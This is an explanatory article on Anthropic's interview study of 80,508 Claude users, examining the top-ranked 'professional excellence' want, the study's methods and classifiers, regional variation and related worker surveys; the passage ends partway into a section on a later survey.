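# Professional excellence as the most common thing Claude users want from AI

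## How Anthropic interviewed 81,000 Claude users

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its AI model, Claude, about their hopes and fears about AI. It sorted what they wanted from AI into nine categories. The most common was professional excellence, which was the main hope of 18.8% of users, or about 15,000 people. These users hoped AI would do their routine tasks so that they could spend their time on higher-value work and harder problems and master their profession.

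One version of Claude conducted the interviews, and Claude, given different instructions, then read the transcripts and sorted them into categories. Saffron Huang of Anthropic led the project, designed and ran the analysis, and wrote the report, *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Anthropic published it on 18 March 2026, with 24 other people listed as authors.

Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever done, meaning one based on what people say in their own words rather than on boxes they tick. The two largest earlier studies it found, the USC Shoah Foundation's Visual History Archive and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor", each had about 60,000 participants. According to benn's *Compacting*, the World Bank's project took almost 400 people two years in 23 countries. Anthropic took a little over three months from the first interview to the report.

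### Who took part

The interviewer, called Anthropic Interviewer, is Claude with instructions to hold a conversational interview. It asks a set list of questions and can make up follow-up questions based on the person's answers. Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool on 4 December 2025, with results from a trial on 1,250 professionals whom the company recruited through websites for paid online tasks. For the trial, Claude drafted the questions from a statement of the research goals, and researchers edited the draft before the interviews began. The trial was a separate study, and its participants are not among the 80,508.

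The same announcement opened the public study, which ran for one week. A pop-up in Claude.ai, where people chat with Claude, invited users to take part. One user saw the pop-up, titled "Your vision for the future of AI", on 9 December and later published the whole conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508*.

Anthropic reports that it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but the terms at launch admitted only users of the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. According to Anthropic's data terms for the interviews, the interview tool did not run in Claude for Work, the version for businesses, or in the API that developers use to build Claude into their own software. People who used Claude only through an employer's account therefore could not take part.

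According to the study's appendix, which benn quotes, 112,846 people did an interview. Anthropic discarded about 32,000 of the interviews as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal", leaving 80,508. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?* reports that 97.6% of the remaining people gave substantive answers about what they wanted and 88.1% about what worried them.

The respondents came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Anthropic gives the numbers by region only to the nearest thousand or so:

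| Region | Respondents (approximate) |
|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 |
| Western Europe | 15,000 |
| East Asia | 10,000 |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 |
| South Asia | 5,000 |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 |
| Oceania | 2,000 |
| Middle East | 2,000 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 |
| North Africa | 1,000 |
| Central Asia | fewer than 1,000 |

A little under half of the interviewees came from North America and Western Europe. Counts for single countries are harder to find, but Sim's *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* reports 3,219 for the United Kingdom.

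The respondents' occupations are known less reliably than where they lived, because the interviewer had no set question about occupation. Many people mentioned their work in passing, and Claude inferred their occupation and career stage from such remarks. In *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a follow-up analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the respondents.

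### One interview from start to finish

Besides the developer who saw the pop-up on 9 December, at least two participants put their transcripts online. One, a visual-effects artist with ADHD, published the conversation as *Interview with Claude* (2025). The other, a programmer who makes independent games, published it in *what the ai*. The main questions come in the same order and nearly the same words in all three transcripts, but the follow-ups differ.

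The interviewer opens every conversation with the same script. It introduces itself as an AI from Anthropic, says the talk will take 10 to 15 minutes, suggests dictating instead of typing, and asks people to leave out health details and anything that could identify someone else. It then asks a warm-up question, "what's the last thing you used an AI chatbot for?" The artist had used one to find out why privacy software had broken the wifi on a desktop computer, and the developer had used one to write code and reword a social media post.

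The ranking is based on answers to the second question, in which the interviewer asks what people would have AI help with if they could "wave a magic wand" and choose anything in their lives. Anthropic calls the answer a person's "vision", and this section calls it a "want". The artist wanted an assistant that used their messages and calendar and acted without being asked. The developer wanted help with "researching, organizing, planning, exploring and thinking", because small tasks kept delaying the part of a project where they could add the most. The game maker wanted a "pair modeler", a partner for the technical side of 3D art.

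Next the interviewer asks why people want what they described. It asked the artist, "What's the larger hope behind having that kind of assistant?" and put a very similar question to the game maker. It asked the developer what handing over the small tasks would "free you up to actually do", and then why that role mattered. The game maker talked about finishing more games, and the developer talked about being the conductor of a symphony without playing every instrument. The artist talked about no longer having to worry about forgetting things. The interviewer suggested that the deeper goal was to free up mental bandwidth and asked whether that was right. The artist agreed, and added that life was hard enough already.

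This step matters for the ranking because it let people who first mentioned work say that they really wanted something else, and many did.

The interviewer announces when the interview is about halfway through, then asks the delivery question, which is whether AI has already taken a step towards what the person wants. Anthropic's report gives the wording as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", which a person can answer with yes or no. In all three transcripts, the interviewer instead asks for a time when working with AI "felt like a step toward that vision", and people answered with stories. The artist had boarded a flight before remembering to start a render, the long computation that turns a project file into finished images, and started it from a phone in mid-air. Nothing in the first telling involved AI, so the interviewer asked what part AI had played, a follow-up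 that a questionnaire could not have included. The artist explained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had found the right file from the few details the artist could remember.

The interviewer then asks whether AI might develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", and follows up by asking why that would be contrary. The artist had lost small jobs to AI video generators and was planning to leave the trade. The developer disliked tools that require almost nothing of the user: "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?" The game maker did not want AI to replace human input in art.

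Towards the end, the interviewer returns to one earlier remark and offers to stop there if the person has had enough. It then sums up what it has heard, thanks the person, and asks whether there is anything else Anthropic should understand. The developer answered this last question by describing a stressful period some years before, when a chatbot had made things worse. According to the appendix, the research team had not fully expected such candour and attributed it partly to the format, because opening up is easy when the listener is not a person.

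### From transcripts to percentages

Eighty thousand conversations were too many for a small team to read, so Anthropic had Claude read them. Each classifier in the study was Claude with a prompt telling it to read an interview and assign it to categories. Anthropic built classifiers for what people wanted, whether they were getting it, what they feared, what they did for a living (if they mentioned it) and, on a scale from 1 to 7, how they felt about AI overall.

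An algorithm first grouped similar answers, and the researchers derived their categories from those groups. Professional excellence is therefore a name for a cluster of answers, and respondents didn't have to pick it from a list or use those words. The appendix calls the classifiers "hand-validated", which presumably means that people checked some of the labels against their own reading of the transcripts.

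In the follow-up on economics, for example, Claude rated how much more productive each person seemed to have become, again from 1 to 7. It gave a 5 to someone who had finished a four-hour job in half the time and a 2, meaning no change, to someone who had needed several attempts to get a website's code fixed. The respondents never saw the scale. Anthropic notes that inferences of this kind can be wrong because they rely on what people happened to mention.

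For wants, the classifier used single-label coding, which put each interview only in the category that fitted what the person most wanted. One artist hoped for an assistant that would further a career, keep a calendar, order groceries and make up for a poor memory. Claude chose one category for that interview, so the artist counts once and the other hopes do not appear in the ranking. As a result, the shares for the nine wants, plus the 1% of respondents who did not name any, add up to almost exactly 100%, and one category's share can rise only if another's falls.

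Anthropic allowed each interview to carry several labels for concerns because, it says, people tended to raise several distinct worries, 2.3 on average. The shares for the 13 main concerns therefore add up to about 194%. This means the percentages for concerns measure something different from the percentages for what people wanted. The 18.8% for professional excellence is the share of people who wanted it most, while the 22.3% for worries about jobs and the economy is the share who mentioned the subject at all. Anthropic appears to have given each delivery answer only one label, since the published shares sum to 100%.

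Other classifiers identified benefits and harms mentioned anywhere in the conversation, such as time saved or skills lost, and recorded whether the person had experienced them or only expected them. A respondent who wanted professional excellence could therefore also be counted as mentioning time-saving as a benefit. Half of all respondents mentioned saving time, but only 11.1% had free time as their main want.

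### Consent, storage and quotes

Before people agreed to take part, Anthropic told them that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without personally identifying information. At the end, the interviewer repeated that the company would publish its findings and use them in building Claude. Anthropic's data terms let it keep the interviews for up to five years and use them to improve its models and services. If a participant had switched on Claude's memory feature, the interviewer could draw on that person's earlier conversations, but the interview answers did not enter Claude's memory. The developer found that the answers did not stay in the user's chat history either, so outsiders can read a whole interview only if the participant saved it.

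Anthropic removed identifying details from the responses before its researchers analysed them. Claude then selected quotes it judged representative, and people reviewed them by hand to remove anything that could still identify a respondent. The published quotes are usually a sentence or two long and give the respondent's occupation, country or both, such as "Healthcare worker, United States of America". Anthropic also published a larger collection online as a "Quote Wall", which readers can filter by region, want and concern.

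Anthropic also blacked out the names of other companies' AI products. People mentioned these products because the questions were about AI and chatbots in general. For example, the artist who complained about lost work named several image and video generators, and Claude does not produce images or video.

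## Professional excellence and the eight other wants

The table gives the whole ranking of what people most wanted from AI. The last column multiplies each share by the 80,508 respondents.

| Want | What these people hoped for | Share | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | To hand routine tasks to AI and spend the time on more valuable work, harder problems and mastering their profession | 18.8% | 15,100 |
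| Personal transformation | To grow as a person or feel better, with AI as a guide, coach or companion | 13.7% | 11,000 |
| Life management | To keep daily life in order, with AI looking after schedules and the many things one has to remember | 13.5% | 10,900 |
| Time freedom | To spend less time on work and chores and more on family, friends, hobbies, travel and rest | 11.1% | 8,900 |
| Financial independence | To earn, invest or build enough to be free of money worries | 9.7% | 7,800 |
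| Societal transformation | To see AI help solve problems such as disease, poverty and climate change | 9.4% | 7,600 |
| Entrepreneurship | To start and grow a business, with AI doing work that would otherwise take a team | 8.7% | 7,000 |
| Learning and growth | To gain knowledge and skills, with AI as a personal teacher | 8.4% | 6,800 |
| Creative expression | To make the art, games, music, films or books they could imagine but not produce | 5.6% | 4,500 |
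| No stated want | | 1% | 800 |

Professional excellence is the largest group, about 4,100 people ahead of personal transformation. But fewer than one in five respondents wanted it most, and about 64,600 wanted one of the other eight things more. Anthropic calls the top place "perhaps unsurprising", since people use AI so heavily for work.

The order means less further down the ranking, where the gaps are small. Only about 160 people separate personal transformation from life management, and the four wants from financial independence to learning and growth are within 1.3 percentage points of each other.

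### What professional excellence covers

Anthropic defines professional excellence as wanting to get rid of routine tasks and do more meaningful work instead. Mastery is only one of several uses for the freed time. This definition is narrower and more ordinary than the name, which could suggest a wish to perform like a top expert or to have AI supply expertise that one lacks.

By definition, a clear case of professional excellence involves both handing routine tasks to AI and doing better work. Someone who wants AI to finish the day's work early so that they can go home is not a clear case, because they want to get rid of routine tasks but have no plans for better work. Nor is someone who wants AI to teach them a new trade, since they may have no routine tasks to hand over yet.

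Press summaries vary in how well they keep to this. Sim mentions both the automation and the strategic or more valuable tasks it makes room for, but leaves out mastery. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes the most common answer as something close to "give me my life back". That would fairly describe time freedom or life management, but the same article correctly gives professional excellence as the largest category, at roughly 19%. The phrase is accurate only as a summary of several smaller wants combined.

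Anthropic illustrates professional excellence with a quote from a healthcare worker in the United States who receives 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses. Documentation used to take much of the worker's mental effort. AI has relieved that pressure, leaving the worker with more patience for the nurses and more time to explain things to family members. These are presumably the patients' families. If the worker meant their own, the quote would fit time freedom better.

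For the healthcare worker, the more valuable work was talking to people properly, which was already part of the job but had been crowded out by paperwork. This work is not strategic in any business sense, and the worker did not mention a promotion, a bigger role or harder problems.

It also describes something that has already happened, although the category is about hopes. Most of the quotes Anthropic printed beside the nine wants do the same. People often explained what they wanted by describing a time when they got some of it.

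The software developer who wanted to hand over small tasks and act as the conductor fits the definition more closely. Anthropic has not published its labels for individual interviews, so outsiders can't check how the classifier labeled this one, but professional excellence seems the most likely category.

Harder problems are not always welcome. In its follow-up on economics, Anthropic quotes another software developer, who said that once AI arrived, project managers "started giving harder and harder tickets" (the individual tasks and bugs that programmers work on). The developer was complaining, even though spending more time on difficult work nominally fits the definition of professional excellence. The natural reading of "more meaningful" is that people in the professional excellence group wanted to choose the harder work for themselves.

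### Where it borders on the other wants

With only one label per interview, the classifier had to make some close choices, as several of the published quotes show.

An entrepreneur in Cameroon told the interviewer that AI had brought them to a "professional level in cybersecurity, UX design, marketing, and project management" at once. (UX design is the work of making a product easy to use.) Anthropic printed the quote under entrepreneurship, which is understandable given the rest of it, although this part alone sounds like professional mastery. The entrepreneur lives in a country with little technology and cannot risk many failures. They needed a payment platform that worked in their region, and AI found one in 30 seconds, a search they thought would have taken a month. Someone looking for a payment platform is usually trying to sell something, and a small company would normally hire several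 people to cover the four skills.

That suggests a rough way to tell the two wants apart. People who want professional excellence want to spend more time on the best part of their profession, while those who want entrepreneurship need to do many jobs at once, most of them outside their training, because they have nobody else to do them. The two wants are still hard to separate for the self-employed, who have both problems.

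People who want time freedom and people who want professional excellence both want AI to take work off their hands. They differ in how they want to use the saved time, and some people wanted to split it between the two. A software engineer in the United States, who had used AI to cut a 173-day process to 3 days, said the best part was the "freedom to grow my career without sacrificing time with loved ones". Career growth fits under professional excellence, and time with loved ones fits under time freedom. Anthropic used the quote as an example of faster work and did not say which want the engineer was counted under.

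A freelancer in Japan is much easier to classify. This person hoped to "use less brain power on client problems" and have time to read more books. Someone seeking professional excellence would want to think harder about client problems, at least the interesting ones.

Professional excellence overlaps with learning partly because of how the two are defined. Professional excellence includes mastering one's profession, while learning and growth includes developing skills and mastering complex subjects. A person in Ukraine used Claude to learn the programming language C# and the database language SQL, which led to a junior position at an IT company whose staff can defer military mobilisation. Anthropic used the story to show that AI had helped people learn. But the learner had gained a skill, a career and, in their words, "freedom of movement", and it is unclear from the published quote which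 of the three they had most hoped for.

Life management also overlaps with professional excellence, though less obviously. Anthropic's example is a manager or executive in Denmark who said that if AI really took over the mental load, it would give back "something priceless: undivided attention". The quote ends before the manager explains what the attention would be for. Life management is a good label if it was for the people at home, but if it was for difficult decisions at the office, the manager wanted much the same thing as the healthcare worker with the text messages. The classifier had the whole interview, and the interviewer normally asked about this, so the choice may have been easier than it looks from one sentence.

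### Which workers wanted it

Anthropic's report breaks wants down by region but not by occupation. It compares occupations on other measures, such as how often lawyers had run into AI's mistakes, and the follow-up on economics compares them on productivity and fear of job loss. Readers therefore cannot tell whether accountants wanted professional excellence more often than teachers did, or whether programmers make up most of the people who wanted it.

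The two reports quote many people in ordinary jobs about the routine work they were giving to AI. Anthropic did not label these quotes by want, so they illustrate the sort of task involved but cannot be counted toward professional excellence. An accountant quoted in Anthropic's follow-up had built a tool that does a two-hour financing task in 15 minutes. A customer service representative saved a lot of time by having AI write a new reply based on an old one. A market researcher had "no doubt" that AI had improved their capability.

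Lawyers were more divided, sometimes within a single remark. One in Israel used AI to review contracts and save time, but feared losing the ability to read without it. Reading contracts closely is tedious, but it may also be how lawyers become good at their job, in which case handing it over would make the profession harder to master. Another lawyer had given AI very specific rules on how to read a legal document and found that "it diverges every time", so somebody still had to check the result.

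Some people used AI for work that had nothing to do with their job. A delivery driver was starting an online shop with Claude's help, and a landscaper was building a music application. If the classifier followed the definitions, it would probably put the driver under entrepreneurship or financial independence, and the landscaper under creative expression or entrepreneurship. So a person's occupation is a poor guide to what they wanted. Professional excellence best fits people who like some part of their present work and can't get to it often enough.

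### What the other respondents wanted

Personal transformation, the second most common want, is the most mixed of the nine. Anthropic reports that 24% of the people in this group wanted a partner to think and collaborate with, 21% wanted support with their mental health, 8% wanted help with their physical health and 5% wanted a romantic connection with AI. The last group is about 550 people, or 0.7% of everyone interviewed. As an example of personal transformation, Anthropic quotes a person in Hungary who said AI had "modeled emotional intelligence" for them, and that they could then behave the same way with humans and become a better person.

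The people who wanted life management had a more practical request. Many said they had trouble with executive function, the mental abilities people use to plan, remember and finish things, and they described AI as scaffolding that did some of this for them. The visual-effects artist with ADHD who wanted an assistant is probably a typical case. An entrepreneur in a creative industry in the United States hoped software could provide the sort of personal assistant that the head of a large bank would have, who notices problems and fixes them early.

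The example for time freedom is a software engineer in Mexico who used to work late and can now leave on time, pick up the children from school, feed them and play with them. The engineer's job is relevant here only because of its hours.

Financial independence and entrepreneurship are hard to separate because Anthropic's definition of financial independence includes building a business. The difference seems to be the purpose of the business. An entrepreneur in Honduras, quoted under financial independence, imagined relaxing while AI did the work and built the wealth: "It's a shadow of me, just a very, very long one." By contrast, a former butcher in Chile started a new venture with AI for the money, but by the time of the interview wanted to see it work and help people. The butcher had owned a shop for more than 20 years and had touched a computer only two or three times before the venture.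 Anthropic printed this story as an example of AI making new kinds of work possible, but it also describes the appeal of entrepreneurship well.

Anthropic's example for learning and growth is an Australian parent who asked AI to act as tutor and curriculum expert and prepare materials for their eldest child. The child's school report had arrived the day before the interview, with grades of "Above" or "Well Above" standard in every academic subject. The category therefore includes people who wanted AI to teach someone else. It also includes learning out of pure curiosity, perhaps its clearest difference from professional excellence, where the learning has to be useful at work.

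Creative expression was the least common of the nine. A software engineer in France said that making a game before AI had taken three years and meant scaling back the original ambitions. People in this group already had ideas but lacked the time, money or technical skill to carry them out. The independent game maker who wanted a partner for the technical side of 3D art seems similar, though a classifier could also have labeled that interview as a professional asking for help with the tedious part of the job.

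Societal transformation is the only want on the list that is mainly about other people. Anthropic defines it as using AI for the good of humanity rather than for personal gain, but many of these hopes had personal origins. A software engineer in Poland whose daughter has a neural disorder hoped that faster progress in AI would contribute to a cure and give her the same chances as everyone else. Healthcare was the most frequent theme. People hoped for earlier cancer detection, faster drug discovery and wider access to treatment, and many had lost relatives, lived with a chronic illness or watched someone close to them get a wrong or late diagnosis. Education came next. People in low- and middle-income countries often hoped that AI would make the quality of children's education depend less on their family's wealth. Others wanted AI to end drudgery, repair broken institutions or deal with global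 crises.

### How wants differed by region

Anthropic describes the wish for professional excellence as nearly universal. The other wants varied more by region. In general, people in wealthier regions, where AI is already more common, more often wanted help managing a complicated life, and people in developing regions more often wanted AI to open up opportunities.

| Want | Where it was unusually common | Regional share, where reported | Share of all respondents |
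|---|---|---|---|
| Life management | North America, Oceania | | 13.5% |
| Entrepreneurship | Africa, South and Central Asia, Middle East, Latin America and the Caribbean | 16% in Sub-Saharan Africa | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | Central Asia, South Asia | 14% and 13% | 8.4% |
| Personal transformation | East Asia | 19% | 13.7% |
| Financial independence | East Asia | 15% | 9.7% |

Life management was most popular in rich Western countries, where one respondent described the problem as "cognitive scarcity rather than time poverty". People might have a free hour but too much on their minds to use it. A healthcare professional in the United States, at the height of a career that demanded deep thought and constant attention, was also looking after dying parents and feeling their own body and mind age. Better work alone would not have solved these problems. A software engineer in Denmark used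 to be highly creative, but creativity now came after "the essentials of survival".

In poorer regions, many people hoped AI would let them start a business without the money, staff or infrastructure a business normally needs. An entrepreneur in Uganda said that funding is very hard to get outside the United States and the United Kingdom, so the only way into the market was to build technology that works. Another in Uzbekistan saw a need for IT services but no market for them, and wanted to create one.

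Entrepreneurship was the main want of 16% of the 1,628 respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa, against 8.1% of the 23,480 in North America. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large between samples of this size. *How Different Ecosystems view AI as A Drive For Entrepreneurship*, a commentary by a writer on start-ups, takes these figures from Anthropic's regional charts and attributes the gap to a shortage of risk capital, the money that investors put into young companies that may fail. On this view, AI makes up for missing money, staff and contacts.

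That may well be right, and it agrees with what the Ugandan entrepreneur said. But entrepreneurship could also score higher in Sub-Saharan Africa than in North America because a larger share of its Claude users were already running or planning a business when they signed up, even if the general population had no special interest in it. Most of the would-be founders in the study lived outside Sub-Saharan Africa, since 16% of the African group is about 260 people and 8.1% of the North American group is about 1,900.

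Learning was the other want that stood out in poorer regions. People in Central and South Asia described education as a way out of poverty. They said teacher shortages, high costs and people who guard their knowledge had closed it to many. A student in India had a professor with 60 students and little time for questions, but could ask AI any question at two in the morning, "including the dumb ones". The 14% figure for Central Asia needs some caution because the region had fewer than 1,000 respondents, so it represents fewer than 140 people.

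East Asia does not fit the division between rich and poor regions. Personal transformation reached 19% there, the highest share of any region and about the same as professional excellence's share in the whole study. Financial independence also had its highest share there, at 15%. Together, these two wants account for about a third of East Asian respondents, compared with less than a quarter worldwide.

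Anthropic's researchers noticed that people in the East Asian quotes often connected financial independence with duties to their family. One Korean user wanted money to pay for their parents' retirement and make sure the people they loved were happy.

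## Better work or a better life outside it

The Korean user who hoped for money wanted it for their parents. Better work can also be a means to something else. In the interviews, many people who want AI to take over the routine part of their job want to do the rest of it well, while many others mostly want to get home earlier.

One can therefore read the study in two ways. People may value their work and want AI to help them do it well, or they may want productivity only as a means to having time, money and a clear head for the rest of their lives.

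### The case for better work

The simplest evidence that people want better work, rather than a better life outside it, is that professional excellence ranked first even though the interviewer asked people what lay behind their first answer. Someone who wanted help with email in order to see more of their children should therefore have been classified under time freedom. The people classified under professional excellence had a chance to talk about life outside work and, if the classifier was accurate, mostly kept talking about work.

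Anthropic's trial of the interviewer, published in December 2025, gives more detail about which parts of their work people wanted to keep. Of the 1,250 participants, 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science. All had a main job besides the paid online tasks through which Anthropic found them. In the general group, 17% worked in education, 16% in computing and 14% in arts, design and media. Participants also filled in a short survey. Anthropic published the interview transcripts with their consent, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

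People in the general group wanted to keep the tasks that defined their profession and delegate the routine ones. A pastor hoped AI would save time on administration, "which will free me up to be with the people". Among the creatives, a social media manager was less stressed because AI left more time for filming and editing, their favourite parts of the job. A photographer had cut editing turnaround from 12 weeks to about 3 and used some of the time for small improvements they would once have missed. All 125 creatives said they wanted to stay in control of what they made, though several admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions.

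The scientists don't fit this pattern so neatly. They still wanted better work, but they were willing to share the best part of it with AI. They all wanted AI that could generate hypotheses and design experiments, which are among the least routine parts of research. In practice they used it to write manuscripts and fix code, mostly because they didn't trust it with anything more important.

Nearly half of the interviewees (48%) had considered moving towards jobs managing and overseeing AI systems. This also fits awkwardly with professional mastery. A communications professional expected to end up prompting and checking AI models "rather than actually doing the work myself", and seemed to be predicting this more than hoping for it.

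A more basic problem with using the trial as evidence for the better-work reading is that Anthropic designed it to be about work. Its stated goal for the general group was to understand how people fit AI into their "professional workflows". The answers are good evidence of which tasks people would keep if they had to choose, but not of whether those people would rather have more free time.

### Working with AI, or handing work over

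Trial participants' accounts of how they use AI also differed from Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which a person works on a task with AI, from automation, in which AI does the task for them. Of the participants, 65% said AI's main role in their work was augmentation and 35% said it was automation. Anthropic compared this with its Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use based on samples of real conversations. In the Index, augmentation made up 47% and automation 49%, and Anthropic left the rest unclassified.

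Anthropic suggested five possible explanations. The participants may differ from ordinary Claude users. They may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so that a conversation looks more automated than the work was. They may use other companies' AI for other tasks. Their descriptions may not match what they do, or their use of AI may feel more collaborative to them than it looks in the conversations.

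Some of the gap could also arise because one measure counts people and the other counts conversations. Someone who spends a day writing a report with Claude and also has it translate five emails in separate chats could truthfully say that AI is mainly a collaborator, although five of their six conversations count as automation. The gap therefore doesn't prove that people flatter themselves, but it is still a reason for caution about the better-work reading, because many professionals would like to see themselves as working with AI on the hard parts.

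### Which tasks workers want to give away

Better evidence comes from asking workers about particular tasks. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. Workers first gave a short spoken interview about their work. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the whole of each task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), and rated only tasks they knew. Before each rating, they had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if AI took it over.

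The average rating was above 3, or "moderately", for 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% drew strong enthusiasm, with an average of 4 or more. People were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was modest (−0.28).

The reasons they gave resemble Anthropic's definition of professional excellence. When workers gave a rating of 3 or higher, they chose the reason that automation would free up time for "high-value work" in 69% of cases. They chose repetitiveness and the chance of better quality in about 47% of cases each, and stress in about 26%. These workers did not have to be Claude users, so this is some of the best outside support for the better-work reading. However, they chose from reasons the researchers had written, and the most popular one combines saving time with spending it on work. Someone who wanted to leave early could have chosen it because no other option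 was closer.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how involved they wanted to be if AI helped with a task, on a five-step scale from AI doing everything alone to a human being essential throughout. The middle step, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. For almost half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant to automate their work, and their average rating of desire for automation was above 3 for only 17% of their tasks. One wrote "No content creation" but wanted AI to make the workflow less repetitive and tedious.

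*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes people want to give a task away. It draws on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which the people doing them privately think are pointless. In the study, 202 US workers rated 171 tasks on five statements, such as that nothing important would change if they stopped doing the task. The more pointless a task felt, the more they wanted AI to do it. One standard deviation more pointlessness went with 0.39 points more desire for automation on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks.

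Tasks within the same job could differ in how meaningful they felt. One nurse found it highly purposeful to order and interpret diagnostic tests, but less meaningful to record patients' information and vital signs. The healthcare worker in Anthropic's study said something similar about documentation. Processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents were among the tasks that felt most pointless, though Ghia and colleagues point out that such tasks can still matter for compliance or accountability.

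AI may affect more than the dull tasks that workers want to give away. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how the same 202 workers felt about the same 171 tasks, using a patent-based index to identify the tasks that AI is most likely to affect. Workers associated those tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom more than they did the other tasks. The tasks least likely to be affected had more to do with relationships and meeting people in person.

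AI may speed up a creative task without taking it away from anyone, so this result need not be bad news for people who want better work. But for the visual-effects artist who had lost small jobs to video generators, AI had taken over work they wanted to keep. "I really loved my artform," the artist told the interviewer.

### The case for a better life

Anthropic, which ran the study, made much of the case for the better-life reading itself. It reported that many people began by talking about productivity but, when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, turned out to care more about life outside work. People who talked about automating email, for example, wanted more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said AI had made them more efficient and, the previous Tuesday, had let them "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks".

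Anthropic sees financial independence as time freedom taken further, since people who want it hope to stop depending on work, not just to finish it sooner. The report ends by saying that most of the wants come down to a hope that AI will help people "live better, not simply work faster".

The Next Web makes a stronger claim, that productivity was "a vocabulary people had borrowed from the technology itself" and that behind it was a much older wish for relief from the mental load of modern life. It says people in every region and language wanted time most. This view has some merit, because AI companies advertise speed and automation, so people who are asked about AI will probably mention those first, whatever they care about most.

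But the claim about time goes well beyond what the numbers support. Only 11.1% of respondents mainly wanted time freedom. The Next Web also counts "time to think", which many people would like to have at work. The healthcare worker freed from documentation used at least part of the gain at work, with the nurses.

Anthropic's version is safer but vaguer. Its report says that "many" people moved from productivity to something else, without saying how many. The phrase "live better" also covers almost everyone. For people who love their jobs, doing them well is a large part of living better, so the phrase applies to them as much as to people who want to work as little as possible.

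### Adding up the wants

Anthropic also sorted the nine wants into larger groups. It says roughly a third of people wanted to make room for life, a quarter wanted better and more fulfilling work, and about a fifth wanted to become someone better. A smaller share wanted to make something or to fix the world.

The report does not list which wants belong to the first two groups, but their totals can be reconstructed from the individual percentages. Professional excellence (18.8%) and entrepreneurship (8.7%) add up to 27.5%, or about 22,100 people. Life management (13.5%), time freedom (11.1%) and financial independence (9.7%) add up to 34.3%, or about 27,600 people. The largest group of wants is therefore about life outside work, even though the most common single want is professional excellence.

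Other groupings are just as defensible, and several of them reverse the order:

| Way of counting | Better work | Better life outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apparent grouping | 27.5% | 34.3% |
| Leave out financial independence | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| Count financial independence as work | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Add learning and growth to work | 35.9% | 34.3% |
| Move entrepreneurship to life outside work | 18.8% | 43.0% |
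| Add personal transformation to life outside work | 27.5% | 48.0% |

The choice of column for financial independence makes the most difference, because people who want to build a business and people who want passive income probably feel very differently about work. Entrepreneurship is hard to place for a similar reason. The motives of the former butcher in Chile changed along the way, so the correct column would have depended on when the interview took place.

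Even with Anthropic's grouping, the lead is fairly fragile. If a quarter of the people under life management mainly wanted a clear head for work, counting them under work instead would produce a tie at 30.9%. The Danish manager who longed for "undivided attention" could be one of them.

Whether professional excellence ranks first also depends on how the categories are drawn. If the researchers had treated life management and time freedom as one want, the combined category would have come first with 24.6%. Entrepreneurship and financial independence together would have reached 18.4%, just short of professional excellence. Either merger would have been reasonable, since both pairs overlap a good deal. But neither side has a majority in any row of the table, so neither "people want better work" nor "people want their lives back" describes most of the respondents.

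### Did the follow-up uncover a deeper want or suggest one?

The view that people want a better life outside work depends heavily on what they said after the interviewer asked about their larger hopes. If they already wanted these things, their second answer is better evidence than their first, but if the question gave them the idea, the study may have undercounted people who just wanted to be good at their jobs.

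Some answers are hard to attribute to prompting. The Colombian office worker remembered a particular Tuesday and meal, and people don't usually make up such details to please an interviewer. It is also normal for people to describe a task in their first answer and its purpose in their second.

The wording of the question is a bit worrying, though. The interviewer asked the game maker what a partner for 3D art would "open up in your life" and asked the artist what an assistant would make possible "beyond just better planning". Both phrases suggest that the first answer was too small, and more time with one's family is an easy and respectable thing to say next. The question also tends to push people toward answers about life outside work, because nearly any work goal leads there if one keeps asking what it is for, while few people feel they have to explain why they want to have dinner with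 their mother.

In the public transcripts, the push had little effect. The developer in *anthropic research subject #80,508* and the game maker in *what the ai* both kept talking about what they wanted to make. One follow-up question to the developer was about "the work you want to put out into the world", which, if anything, pushed the other way.

The artist's answer in *Interview with Claude* is more ambiguous. The interviewer suggested mental bandwidth for "the work that actually matters to you", but the artist had just been talking about reminders and groceries, and had mentioned a career only once, in passing. The artist agreed but then gave an answer about life outside work, so the exchange could support either classification.

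Three interviews can't show how often the question changed people's answers, especially as all three people make things for a living or as a hobby and chose to publish what they had said. Anthropic could find out from its existing transcripts by having Claude classify each interview twice, once using only the first answer and once using all of it, and counting the differences. To learn whether the wording mattered, Anthropic would need a new study in which half the participants, chosen at random, were asked a plain "why?" instead. Until then, the best guess is that the question did both, in unknown proportions.

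### What people hoped for when nobody asked a follow-up

Anthropic's later Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, is useful here because it asked about hopes without an interviewer to probe the answers. Anthropic sent it to a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to records of how they used Claude between mid-May and early June, using methods meant to protect their privacy. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents.

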